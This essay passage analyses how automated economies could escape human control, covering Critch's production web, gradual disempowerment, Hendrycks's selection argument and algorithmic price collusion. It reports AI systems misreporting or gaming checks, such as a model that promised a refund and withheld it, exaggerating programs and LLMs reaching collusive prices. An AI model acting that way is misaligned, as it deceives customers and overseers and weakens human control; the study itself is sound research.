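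Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying automaton, also built the standard model of an economy that grows by using its own products. In the model, published in 1937, each process turns one bundle of goods into another a year later, with partly worn machines among the products. Workers appear only as the food and other necessities they consume, and all the surplus is reinvested. He proved that there is a maximum rate at which all the goods can grow together, and that this rate equals the interest rate. The steel loop behaves in the same way. After a year, 10 tonnes of steel invested in a robot yield 4 tonnes of steel and a worn robot that keeps four-fifths of its value, or 8 tonnes, for a total of 12 tonnes and a return of 20%.

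Taking the workers out of von Neumann's growth model removes some inputs but leaves the mathematics unchanged. He assumed that nature supplies unlimited land and raw materials, so his result covers whether such an economy can grow but not where its growth would stop.

### Whether production needs people to buy things

Some critics of Alexander's story reply that nobody has a reason to automate consumption, because consumption is the reason for producing anything. They argue that a tool with no wants of its own would lose nothing by being switched off, and that when part of an economy comes to serve only itself, it is a bubble and will burst.

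The reply confuses two kinds of need. Sellers need buyers, but a buyer can be a firm buying equipment. In the loop's first year, the robot company buys all 400 tonnes of steel and the steel company buys all 40 robots, so nothing goes unsold. The steel company gets more steel out of each robot than it paid for it, so unlike a buyer in a bubble, it doesn't depend on finding another buyer who will pay more.

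The critics have a stronger point about motive, since people do need one to set up and run a firm. An owner who builds a steelworks to supply car makers will close it if the car makers vanish. But a purchasing program with a standing order to buy robots whenever they cost less than 20 tonnes of steel will carry on without wanting anything, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without wanting to.

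Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, builds this point into economic theory. Textbooks treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek treats both as entities that absorb spending in order to maintain themselves, improve or multiply, and that supply services in return. One can describe a machine's behaviour as if it had preferences. His accounts balance when

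*X*ₕ + *X*ₘ = *F*(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ, *A*ₘ*L*ₘ, *T*)

In the equation, *X*ₕ and *X*ₘ are the resources that humans and machines absorb, *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are their labour, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivity, and *T* is something no one can make more of, such as land. The equation allows *X*ₕ to be zero. Korinek notes that a machine can absorb resources without being conscious, and concludes that an economy of, by and for machines is possible.

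In a second set of slides from the same year, *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) calls it a fallacy that people are necessary to provide demand. He describes two extremes. In one, machines receive only their upkeep, while people receive their wages and all the income from land. In the other, machines produce solely for machines. The slides only outline a model. They show that a machine-only economy is possible in standard theory, but not that one is likely.

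The fixed factor *T* makes such an economy dangerous to people. In Korinek's outline, machines with low productivity compete with humans for resources, while sufficiently productive machines can benefit humans. But scarcity of things nobody can reproduce still threatens anyone who has to bid for them. If a robot company can earn $3,000 a year from a hectare and a family growing its own food can pay only $1,000, the company gets the land. The family's hunger counts as demand only if the family has something to offer, such as the land itself.

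Human buyers protect some human jobs. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) describes how Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop, because customers liked handwritten notes and hospitality. Coffee-making is easy to mechanise, so the case is good evidence that people will pay to be served by other people. It doesn't apply to trade between machines, because a steel company buying robots has no use for handwritten notes or hospitality.

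The first commenter on Alexander's essay objected instead that even if nearly all of the world's seven billion consumers lost their incomes, a few million extremely rich owners would still be buying. Human demand is therefore unlikely to disappear soon, but it could still become a tiny part of total demand. Alexander wondered how an economy spreading across the galaxy could serve a few billion people, and suggested that it might end up bringing them glacier water from Pluto.

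### Who owns the machines

Alexander had doubts about his own story. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to those companies, and so on, so every firm should serve some human purpose, directly or indirectly. Likewise, even when funds own other funds, the chain of ownership should end with human shareholders, though he added "is this right?" to this second point.

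Full automation might leave the economy with owners, though perhaps very few. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up controlling almost everything. Until now, they explain, capital and labour have complemented each other, so extra hammers are worth less when there are too few workers to use them. Robots that do the workers' jobs would remove this limit on the value of extra capital.

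How capital's share of income changes as capital accumulates depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms swap capital for labour. The share grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one, because returns to capital then fall so fast. The economist Brian Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates are well below one, though he finds it plausible that capable robots would raise the figure. Full automation need not send all income to capital, even in the long run. Bond and Kremens (2023) derive a condition that determines whether it does in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*.

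An economy without owners would require more than a change in which people get the income, and Alexander came close to describing what else it would need. He imagined a philanthropist setting up an automated charity to support mathematics research, which might hold 0.1% of the economy's wealth. He thought the holders of the other 99.9% would keep the economy directed at what humans want, because power would go with wealth.

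But shares of wealth change when owners save at different rates. Suppose the charity reinvests everything it earns in steel and robots, so its wealth grows at the loop's 20% a year. The human owners take 40% of their steel for themselves, so their wealth grows at 4%. After about 48 years the charity owns half of everything. If the law made it pay out 5% of its assets every year, as American private foundations roughly must, reaching half would take about 75 years. The example assumes that returns never fall and that nobody taxes or breaks up the charity, and both assumptions are doubtful over such a period. Still, it shows that an economy that serves no one can arise without anyone intending it, if the law lets a fund reinvest for ever and nobody steps in.

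Alexander asked why anyone would finance a loop with no human purpose, and thought it could happen only by accident. He gave a small example, in which two sellers' pricing programs on a bookselling site raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. Each program set its price as a fixed multiple of the other's, and the product of the two multiples was greater than one, so the prices kept rising. No one bought the book, and a person eventually noticed and corrected the price.

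A loop could also remain after its human customers have gone. The steel and robot companies might both begin as suppliers to car makers. If people stopped buying cars, the two companies could keep trading with each other at a profit, provided the remaining industry still passed the input-output test. Governments might even pay for a loop's missing parts to avoid relying on foreign suppliers for steel, chips and power, and the resulting closed industry could later run without those governments.

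A person can also own a firm without being able to redirect it. Alexander pictures a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the nearest human buyer, each departing slightly from what the layer below it wants. If each layer preserved 99% of the original purpose, about 37% of it would remain after all hundred. A shareholder who saw only a healthy profit could not tell that the purpose had changed.

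He also imagines an automated version of Uber that takes payment in cryptocurrency and spends part of each fare on the computers it runs on. If a government arrested the programmer, the service would continue unless the government also arrested the drivers and passengers. Turchin and Denkenberger describe ransomware that uses the money it collects to pay people to spread and improve it. Both systems depend on people they pay, so they are not closed, but neither has an owner who can stop it.

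The fate of one of Alexander's examples suggests that people may keep more control than he feared. The DAO was an investment fund on the Ethereum network that had no managers and followed its members' votes automatically. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and diverted about a third of its money. The following month, most of those running Ethereum agreed to change the network's records and return the funds. The code had no provision for this, but people could do it because they still ran the computers.

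Taxation is the usual way to redirect wealth without owning it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, consider a stage at which autonomous AI systems produce most goods and absorb a growing share of them. Taxes on wages and human consumption would then raise little revenue, and in the steel loop, where nobody earns a wage or buys anything for personal use, they would raise none. Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the machines' capital, and they treat the choice of rate as a harvesting problem because whatever people take now can't grow for later use.

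In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. If people are less willing to postpone consumption, the best rate is about 11% for capital that earns 20%, the return in the steel loop. A 4% tax would cut the loop's growth from 20% to about 15%, and an 11% tax would cut it to about 7%. In both cases the loop would feed people and keep expanding. The calculation assumes a government can collect the tax, which becomes less certain as the machines' share of the economy grows.

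### When people have nothing left to trade

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger explain how an economy that no longer needs people could threaten human survival. They argue that unemployment alone would not create this threat, even if machines did most of the trading and consuming. Their scenario begins with idealists who set up autonomous corporations to make finance or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Similar corporations later move into mining, oil and forestry and supply the others with raw materials. If some combination of these corporations can sustain and expand an economy without humans, people can no longer use trade as leverage to influence it.

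For example, while the steel loop buys its chips from people, they can demand a share of the steel or insist that it stay away from a river. Once the loop makes its own chips, people can still make these demands, but the loop faces no consequences if it doesn't meet them.

Critch and Krueger call a technology prepotent if people would be unable to stop its transforming effects, and they credit Alan Turing with an early version of the idea in a 1951 lecture. They argue that because people can live only within a narrow range of conditions, an unstoppable economy's use of resources, or its waste, would endanger them by default, even if the corporations weren't hostile. The danger would remain unless the leading corporations together provided something like welfare and environmental protection, for reasons that didn't depend on what people produce.

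They also point out that no one would have launched this economy. Each founder would be responsible for one corporation, and the corporations together might be unstoppable even if no single one was. Reviewing the safety of each company separately would then miss the danger. The argument holds only if some combination of companies can sustain itself, and they don't estimate when or whether that will be true. Critch's later "production web" adds competition between the firms.

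A more recent paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), warns about the period before that point. It argues that AI is lowering the cost of work much faster than people can learn to check it. A firm that uses unchecked AI agents gains immediately, while much of the cost of their mistakes falls later and on others. Each firm therefore has an incentive to check less than society would want, especially if no court or insurer makes it pay for failures.

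The result is work that passes every test and misses its purpose. One of their examples is a tutoring program that earns high satisfaction scores by giving pupils the answers. They measure this hidden loss as

*X* = (1 − τ)(1 − *s*)*L*

*L* is the amount of work the agents do, *s* is the share of that work people can verify, and τ, which runs from 0 to 1, is how closely the agents follow what people intended. With 1,000 units of work, 60% of it verified and τ at 0.9, the loss is 40 units. If the work grows tenfold while the verified share drops to 20% and τ to 0.8, the loss is 1,600 units, forty times as much.

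The loss leaves less output for human consumption and investment. Past a certain point, each extra agent uses up more than it contributes, and the economy becomes what Catalini and colleagues call a Hollow Economy, in which measured output soars but there is less and less that people can use. Having one AI check another may make things worse, since similar systems tend to make the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues think liability rules, better monitoring and training for human checkers could prevent a Hollow Economy. Their model is theoretical, and its conclusion depends on quantities that nobody has measured across an economy, such as the rate at which agents drift from their instructions.

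Over centuries, the steel loop would outlast the Hollow Economy because its robots really do produce steel. In the Hollow Economy, faults build up while the reported figures still look good, and Catalini and colleagues expect a sudden collapse. They compare it to the "flash crash" of 2010, when interacting trading programs helped drain the American stock market of buyers within minutes. A machine economy whose repair robots passed their tests without making proper repairs would eventually fail the input-output condition, so a hollow economy could do great damage without lasting long. If automated firms learned to check one another's work reliably, that would remove one cause of collapse and one of the remaining reasons for employing people.

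Catalini and colleagues also show that how we judge such an economy depends on whose consumption counts. What AI systems consume beyond human purposes is waste if they are only tools, but it might be an inheritance if they are humanity's successors. The second view seems to require someone who can enjoy the inheritance.

### How far present industry is from running alone

Today's AI agents mostly buy and sell on someone's behalf. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, define them as acting for human principals and treat demand for them as derived from what those people want. Hadfield and Koh (2025) think agents that can carry out long tasks with little oversight may spread across the economy within a decade. They list as an open question which institutions markets with such agents would need.

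In small trials, such agents have managed a business with mixed results. In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers while people restocked the shelves, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who asked and lost money. In a second phase, reported that December, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, though people still restocked the shelves and staff could still talk the models into bad deals.

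Progress has been faster in simulated businesses. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year of running a vending machine. It had also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. Management may therefore be one of the easier roles to automate, but the simulation leaves out mechanical faults and the work of producing the drinks.

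Factories can run for long periods with almost no workers present. Xiaomi says its Beijing phone plant, which opened in 2024, can make a phone every second around the clock. Fanuc, the company behind the robot-making plant announced in 1980, uses robots to build other robots and can reportedly leave them unattended for weeks. In early 2025, the humanoid robot maker Apptronik and the manufacturer Jabil announced that Apptronik's robots would work in Jabil's factories and might eventually help build more of themselves. Figure, a rival of Apptronik, described similar plans for its own factory.

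These plants automate only assembly, which is one step in a long supply chain. The phone factory buys its chips and screens, and the robot factories buy their bearings, motors and electronics. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than a year before. That is nearly half the steel loop's growth rate, but this growth happened because car makers and electronics firms bought robots to make things for human customers. The robots could not have replaced themselves.

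Chips are probably the hardest component for an automated economy to produce itself. The most advanced ones require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine contains more than 100,000 parts from several thousand suppliers, and specialists have to install and maintain it. To make its own controllers, an automated economy would have to take over most of that supply network or use older, simpler chips, which might well be good enough for digging and smelting.

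The power supply also depends on people. Skilled workers wind much of the copper in large transformers by hand, and buyers waited more than two years on average for one in 2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. A factory that lost a transformer might therefore stand idle for a long time, even with people working to replace it.

Automated services can depend on people in ways that show only when something fails. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Waymo had programmed them to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the replies came too slowly, and the company suspended the service until the streets were clear.

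## Competition that no one directs

Firms still pay people to wind transformers, restock shelves and answer requests from stranded taxis. Each firm therefore has a reason to automate its own jobs, even if no owner or manager wants an economy without people. Andrew Critch and Krueger had already described how such an economy could threaten human survival. In a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch argued that this competitive pressure could end in human extinction even if no single person, company or machine was the cause.

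### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it tends to play out regardless of which participants carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people lead and choose the route at different times, but the group reaches the restaurant whoever is leading. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's alone.

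The walkers form an optimising system in Flint's sense, with the restaurant as their target. Critch's idea concerns one kind of disturbance, a change in who does what. A company that carries on after its founder leaves can absorb such a change, unlike a band that breaks up without its singer. Critch avoids calling these processes agents because he thinks the term would confuse more than it helps.

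### The production web

Critch's main story, the production web, begins with competing technology companies selling software that studies a firm's cash flow, work and internal relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do almost all of their work. Firms that are slow to adopt it fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

The most automated firms make deals faster than the others and begin to trade mainly among themselves, in materials, property, construction and utilities. New manufacturers can build almost anything if they have materials, a site and electricity. Eventually these firms, like the steel loop, need nothing from outside. Within a few years, software and robots replace their remaining workers, who leave with generous payments.

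Goods become cheap and plentiful. Because human-run banks are too slow for them, the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they would need for an audit. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just keeping them content. The courts can't help, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and the consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the factories for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. Production then gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines don't.

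Oxygen is the least convincing item on that list. At the rate people burn fuel today, using up 1% of the oxygen in the air would take more than 300 years. Farmland and water would run short much sooner.

In one of Critch's variations, software replaces the engineers first, and a later product that decides what to build replaces the managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But some countries relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. In a fast version, trading programs go from release to covering the Earth with factories in little more than a year. All the versions end with people losing control and then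 dying out.

Critch describes competition as a control loop, much like a thermostat. A firm that keeps its human managers has higher costs or closes deals more slowly than its rivals, so it loses customers and must automate or shrink. The loop works the same way whether firms replace managers or engineers first. If a court stops one firm from replacing its managers, rivals take its customers and the industry still becomes more automated. But if a rule applied to every firm, no firm would lose business by keeping people.

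He finds another such process in military deterrence. In his example, two countries each threaten to destroy the other if their warning systems detect an attack, and one system malfunctions. War follows whether machines launch the weapons or people launch them based on the machines' false information, because each country responded to the other's threat by making its own.

Competition can keep firms in a harmful loop even when they know where it leads. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that can all see that automation cuts workers' incomes, and therefore their spending, but still automate more than they would if they decided together. Suppose ten firms sell to the same town, and replacing a worker saves a firm $30,000 a year but costs the ten firms a total of $40,000 in lost profits. The firm that replaces the worker bears a tenth of that loss, $4,000, so it gains $26,000. If all ten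 firms replace a worker, each saves $30,000 but loses $40,000.

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) finds a similar trap among investment firms that use AI to try to beat the market. In the model's equilibrium, AI earns them nothing extra after costs, but any firm that gave it up would do worse than its rivals. Spending on AI therefore keeps growing beyond the level that would be best for society. Both papers show that such traps are possible in theory, but neither measures how many real firms are in one.

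### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms to culture and the state. It gives two reasons why these institutions have served people as well as they have. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions have also needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas, so one that harmed people badly enough weakened itself. Kulveit and colleagues think this need has mattered more than deliberate steering and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

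Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to workers as pay. If machines do the work, most households lose the income that gives firms a reason to serve them. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to replace, which makes replacement more likely. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so high pay would be a poor sign that workers were safe.

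People might stay comfortable while directing a shrinking share of the economy, or they might become unable to afford land, energy and food even though the economy looks rich.

Ideas and customs also compete, since some spread and others die out. A practice that ruined the community following it usually disappeared too, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and read much of what circulates could keep a harmful idea going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the mild early example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 showed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make models from other companies behave like Sydney.

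Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. Some states that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and answer to them less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Automated police wouldn't refuse an order to fire on a crowd, as human police sometimes do. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might be unable to understand them. Oil revenue doesn't always make states less answerable to their citizens, though. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

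Institutions may not correct one another. A state could tax automated firms and pay everyone an income, for example, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The firms could also spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. People who lost influence in one area would then find it harder to defend their influence in the others, even if every AI system did what its user asked.

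People could start to lose influence while they still do most of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If the assistants make their users faster but distort their values, the teams could still win, and more of the important work would then diverge from what people want.

There are few estimates of how long this might take. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, simulates governments that attend to visible crises and neglect slow dangers. In the simulation, their capacity for human decision-making declines beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. No such government exists to test the simulation against, so these figures mostly reflect its assumptions.

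### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes competition in biological terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He relies on the conditions for natural selection that Lewontin set out. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There will be many AI systems, and they will differ from one another.
2. New systems will resemble successful earlier ones, because developers reuse designs, code and data.
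3. Some systems will spread more than others, because firms and armies keep and copy those that serve them best.
4. This selection will be strong, because AI generations are short and competitors cannot afford to wait.
5. Selfish systems will usually spread more than systems that hold back for the sake of people.
6. As such systems become more capable than people and take over more decisions, people will lose control of their future.

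Hendrycks uses "selfish" as biologists do, for anything that spreads its own traits at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose a firm rents out equal numbers of copies of two bookkeeping programs, one honest and one that slightly exaggerates its results. Each year customers renew 80% of the honest copies and 90% of the exaggerating ones, and the firm replaces the rest with new copies of both programs, in the same proportions as the renewed ones. After ten years, about three-quarters of the copies exaggerate, although no customer wanted that.

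AI systems clearly vary, and developers copy the successful ones, so most of the dispute concerns the claim about selfishness. One objection is that many animals cooperate by helping relatives or returning favours. Hendrycks replies that these mechanisms would favour cooperation among AI systems more than cooperation with people, who are not their relatives and will have less and less to offer in return.

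The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development looks more like breeding domestic animals than like evolution in the wild. Breeders made dogs tamer than wolves by choosing which animals had offspring, and AI developers can select for obedience too. But Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems which copied themselves without supervision could be very dangerous. Even when people do the choosing, selection can favour only what they can observe, so the bookkeeping firm's customers would have to check the accounts to select for honesty.

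*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, similarly predicts, without drawing on biology, that companies will replace human managers because keeping them would be an immediate disadvantage. It also predicts that once software sets the pace of business, companies will need still more software to keep up.

### The flash crash and pricing algorithms

Markets have already produced outcomes that no participant intended. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

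High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, until the exchange's safety system paused trading in them for five seconds and prices began to recover. Meanwhile, many traders had pulled out of the market for individual shares, some of which sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. In 2015 the American authorities charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel in order to mislead the market. Nobody is known to have planned the crash.

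Pricing programs can settle on high prices without any agreement between sellers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two sellers whose programs learned by trial and error which prices earned most over time. Each program chose from 15 prices and stored data from only the previous round. The programs had no information about the market and no way to communicate except through prices. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92.

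Over 1,000 runs, the programs' profits averaged 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to high prices. The programs had learned to punish undercutting without being told to. However, learning this took about 850,000 rounds, which would be more than a year and a half for a shop that changed its prices every minute.

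Language models are much quicker to reach prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar market with instructions to seek long-run profit. The models reached such prices within 300 rounds. When the researchers added to the instructions that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

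In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), AI agents decided how much to produce and how much to invest in cutting costs. Their investments were close to the best possible, but medium-sized and large firms kept output low, which pushed prices above the competitive level. The paper suggests that regulators might need to watch only the largest firms.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations and inferred from sudden changes in pricing which had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

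One person can sometimes break the pattern. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) analyses a market in which AI agents set prices and one seller goes back to setting them by hand. If that seller was earning no more than the median profit, the price falls to a level roughly proportional to ln(*N*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of sellers. The price with 100 sellers would then be about a fifth of the price with ten. The proof assumes that products are identical and that customers always buy from the cheapest seller.

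The pricing studies support only part of Critch's story. Nobody asked the programs to collude, but their owners gained and only the customers lost. In the production web, the owners lose too. The flash crash hurt many of its participants, but it ended after a five-second pause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of human influence as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of restoring it. In all these markets, people could still stop the programs, cancel the trades or change the rules, and the computers needed people to power and repair them. None of the programs took anything that people need to live. These cases show that a group of programs can do something that none of their owners asked for, but they are not evidence that such a process could permanently escape human control or cause extinction.

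### Whether agents or structure matter more

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Critch's story describes a familiar failure of alignment, since the management programs in the production web do not try to do what their owners want. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked how the shareholders could lose so much if the programs served them. An aligned program would also automate, trade and invest, but it would pay out the proceeds when the shareholders asked. It would warn the board about where the economy was heading, and if food or air ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

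Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A firm can raise its share price by polluting the place where its shareholders live, or by ruining another company whose shares they own.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can weaken it. In the scenario, the board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without waiting for them. Every board would like the others to keep their meetings, but none will keep its own while rivals move faster. Small faults might also add up over many decisions, as they do across Alexander's hundred layers of companies, unless somebody corrects them.

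Christiano considered a program that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board wants a textbook example of misalignment. His disagreement with Critch was therefore partly about what "misalignment" means, but they also disagreed about where extra research would help most. Christiano favoured making individual systems more trustworthy. Critch thought companies already had good reasons to pay for that, and that too few people were studying how rival companies and countries could agree to slow down. Kosoy suggested that sufficiently aligned systems could work out such agreements themselves.

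Christiano also argued that people could preserve what they value at a small cost. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return, the share would fall by only about a third, and the group would end up almost 7,000 times as rich as before.

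His argument depends on people consuming very little of their income. Suppose one group reinvested 25% of its income, roughly the share that the world saves today, and everyone else reinvested everything. By the time the group was ten times as rich as before, its share of total wealth would have fallen to a thousandth of what it had been. It could easily be outbid for land, despite being richer. But people that rich could save much more of their income without going short.

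A review of Critch's post criticised his stories for assuming that much of the economy always adopts the most efficient method. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers may turn against automation, as some of Starbucks's did. Both affect the speed of the process more than its direction. If automated firms start with 1% of an industry's output, and the ratio of their output to everyone else's grows by 20% a year, they reach half after about 25 years. If the ratio grows by only 2% a year, they need about 230 years, which gives people far longer to change the rules. But if customers pay enough extra for human service, automated firms may never take over the industry.

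Governments could also step in. In the same debate, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that a few powerful states can regulate companies or shut them down, and have gone to war over much less than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn leaders of the danger, and that a bargain should be possible because so few governments would need to agree. He acknowledged that this might change if small firms or countries could match the great powers in AI or weapons.

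Critch feared that no single step would look serious enough to bring leaders together. One part of a society might put efficiency ahead of everything else, making its country more powerful, and a rival country might copy it to keep up. By the time the leaders were worried, they might no longer be able to reverse the change. Another participant added that leaders might trust AI systems in military matters because the systems had done well elsewhere. In 2021 Critch put the chance that this kind of competition would cause human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. These were personal judgements. Shulman thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk.

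Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, although people who feel threatened organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, because their laws and institutions differ.

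The machine-breakers did not stop the spread of machinery, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and policing to make revolt much harder. Differences between countries may protect human influence better than protest does. A region that kept people in charge of its farms, factories and army would still have the means to restore human influence there, if it could resist pressure from more automated neighbours.

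## How much agency such systems need

Competition can produce an economic outcome that nobody chose, but the members of Critch's production web still make choices. Boards compare costs, managers buy software, and the software searches for better deals. The abandoned mines might contain nothing that chooses in this way. Whether they could spread and last for centuries without choosing depends partly on what counts as choosing, and philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests for that.

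### Predicting a system from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as an agent whenever that is the most useful way to predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. The observer assumes that the system has beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what is rational given them. Dennett imagined Martians who could use physics alone to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phoned in an order for 500 shares. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market.

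Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" follows rules that link inputs to outputs, such as turning whenever there is a wall in front. An "agent" usually takes whichever action best serves some goal. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = *A*/(*A* + *D*)

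*A* and *D* are the probabilities that the agent and device explanations gave to what the system actually did.

The test case was a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. That balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient route to it was good evidence of a goal.

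A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does. The Go program AlphaGo includes a network that can play well without searching ahead. Listing the network's settings would take a very long time, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. A system can count as an agent on this test even if nobody built planning into it.

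MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, put such judgements on a scale. Suppose a piece of cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it with probability *p*. Its score is

ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

The score measures how much better one can predict the mouse by assuming that it cares about the cheese than by guessing at random. It is 0 if *p* is 0.5, 0.19 if *p* is 0.8, and 0.69 if the mouse always goes to the cheese. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its movements equally well.

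In a larger test, a simulated player had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. A perfect player's score fell as the researchers enlarged the target, since hitting an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. The score also depends on which goal the researchers choose to measure. Any system that behaves predictably looks fully goal-directed if the goal is simply to take the actions it takes, and a system may score low because nobody measured what it was pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score describes behaviour only under the conditions they observed.

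### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. This excludes systems that serve a goal only by accident. The paper gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe, which would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm, by contrast, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

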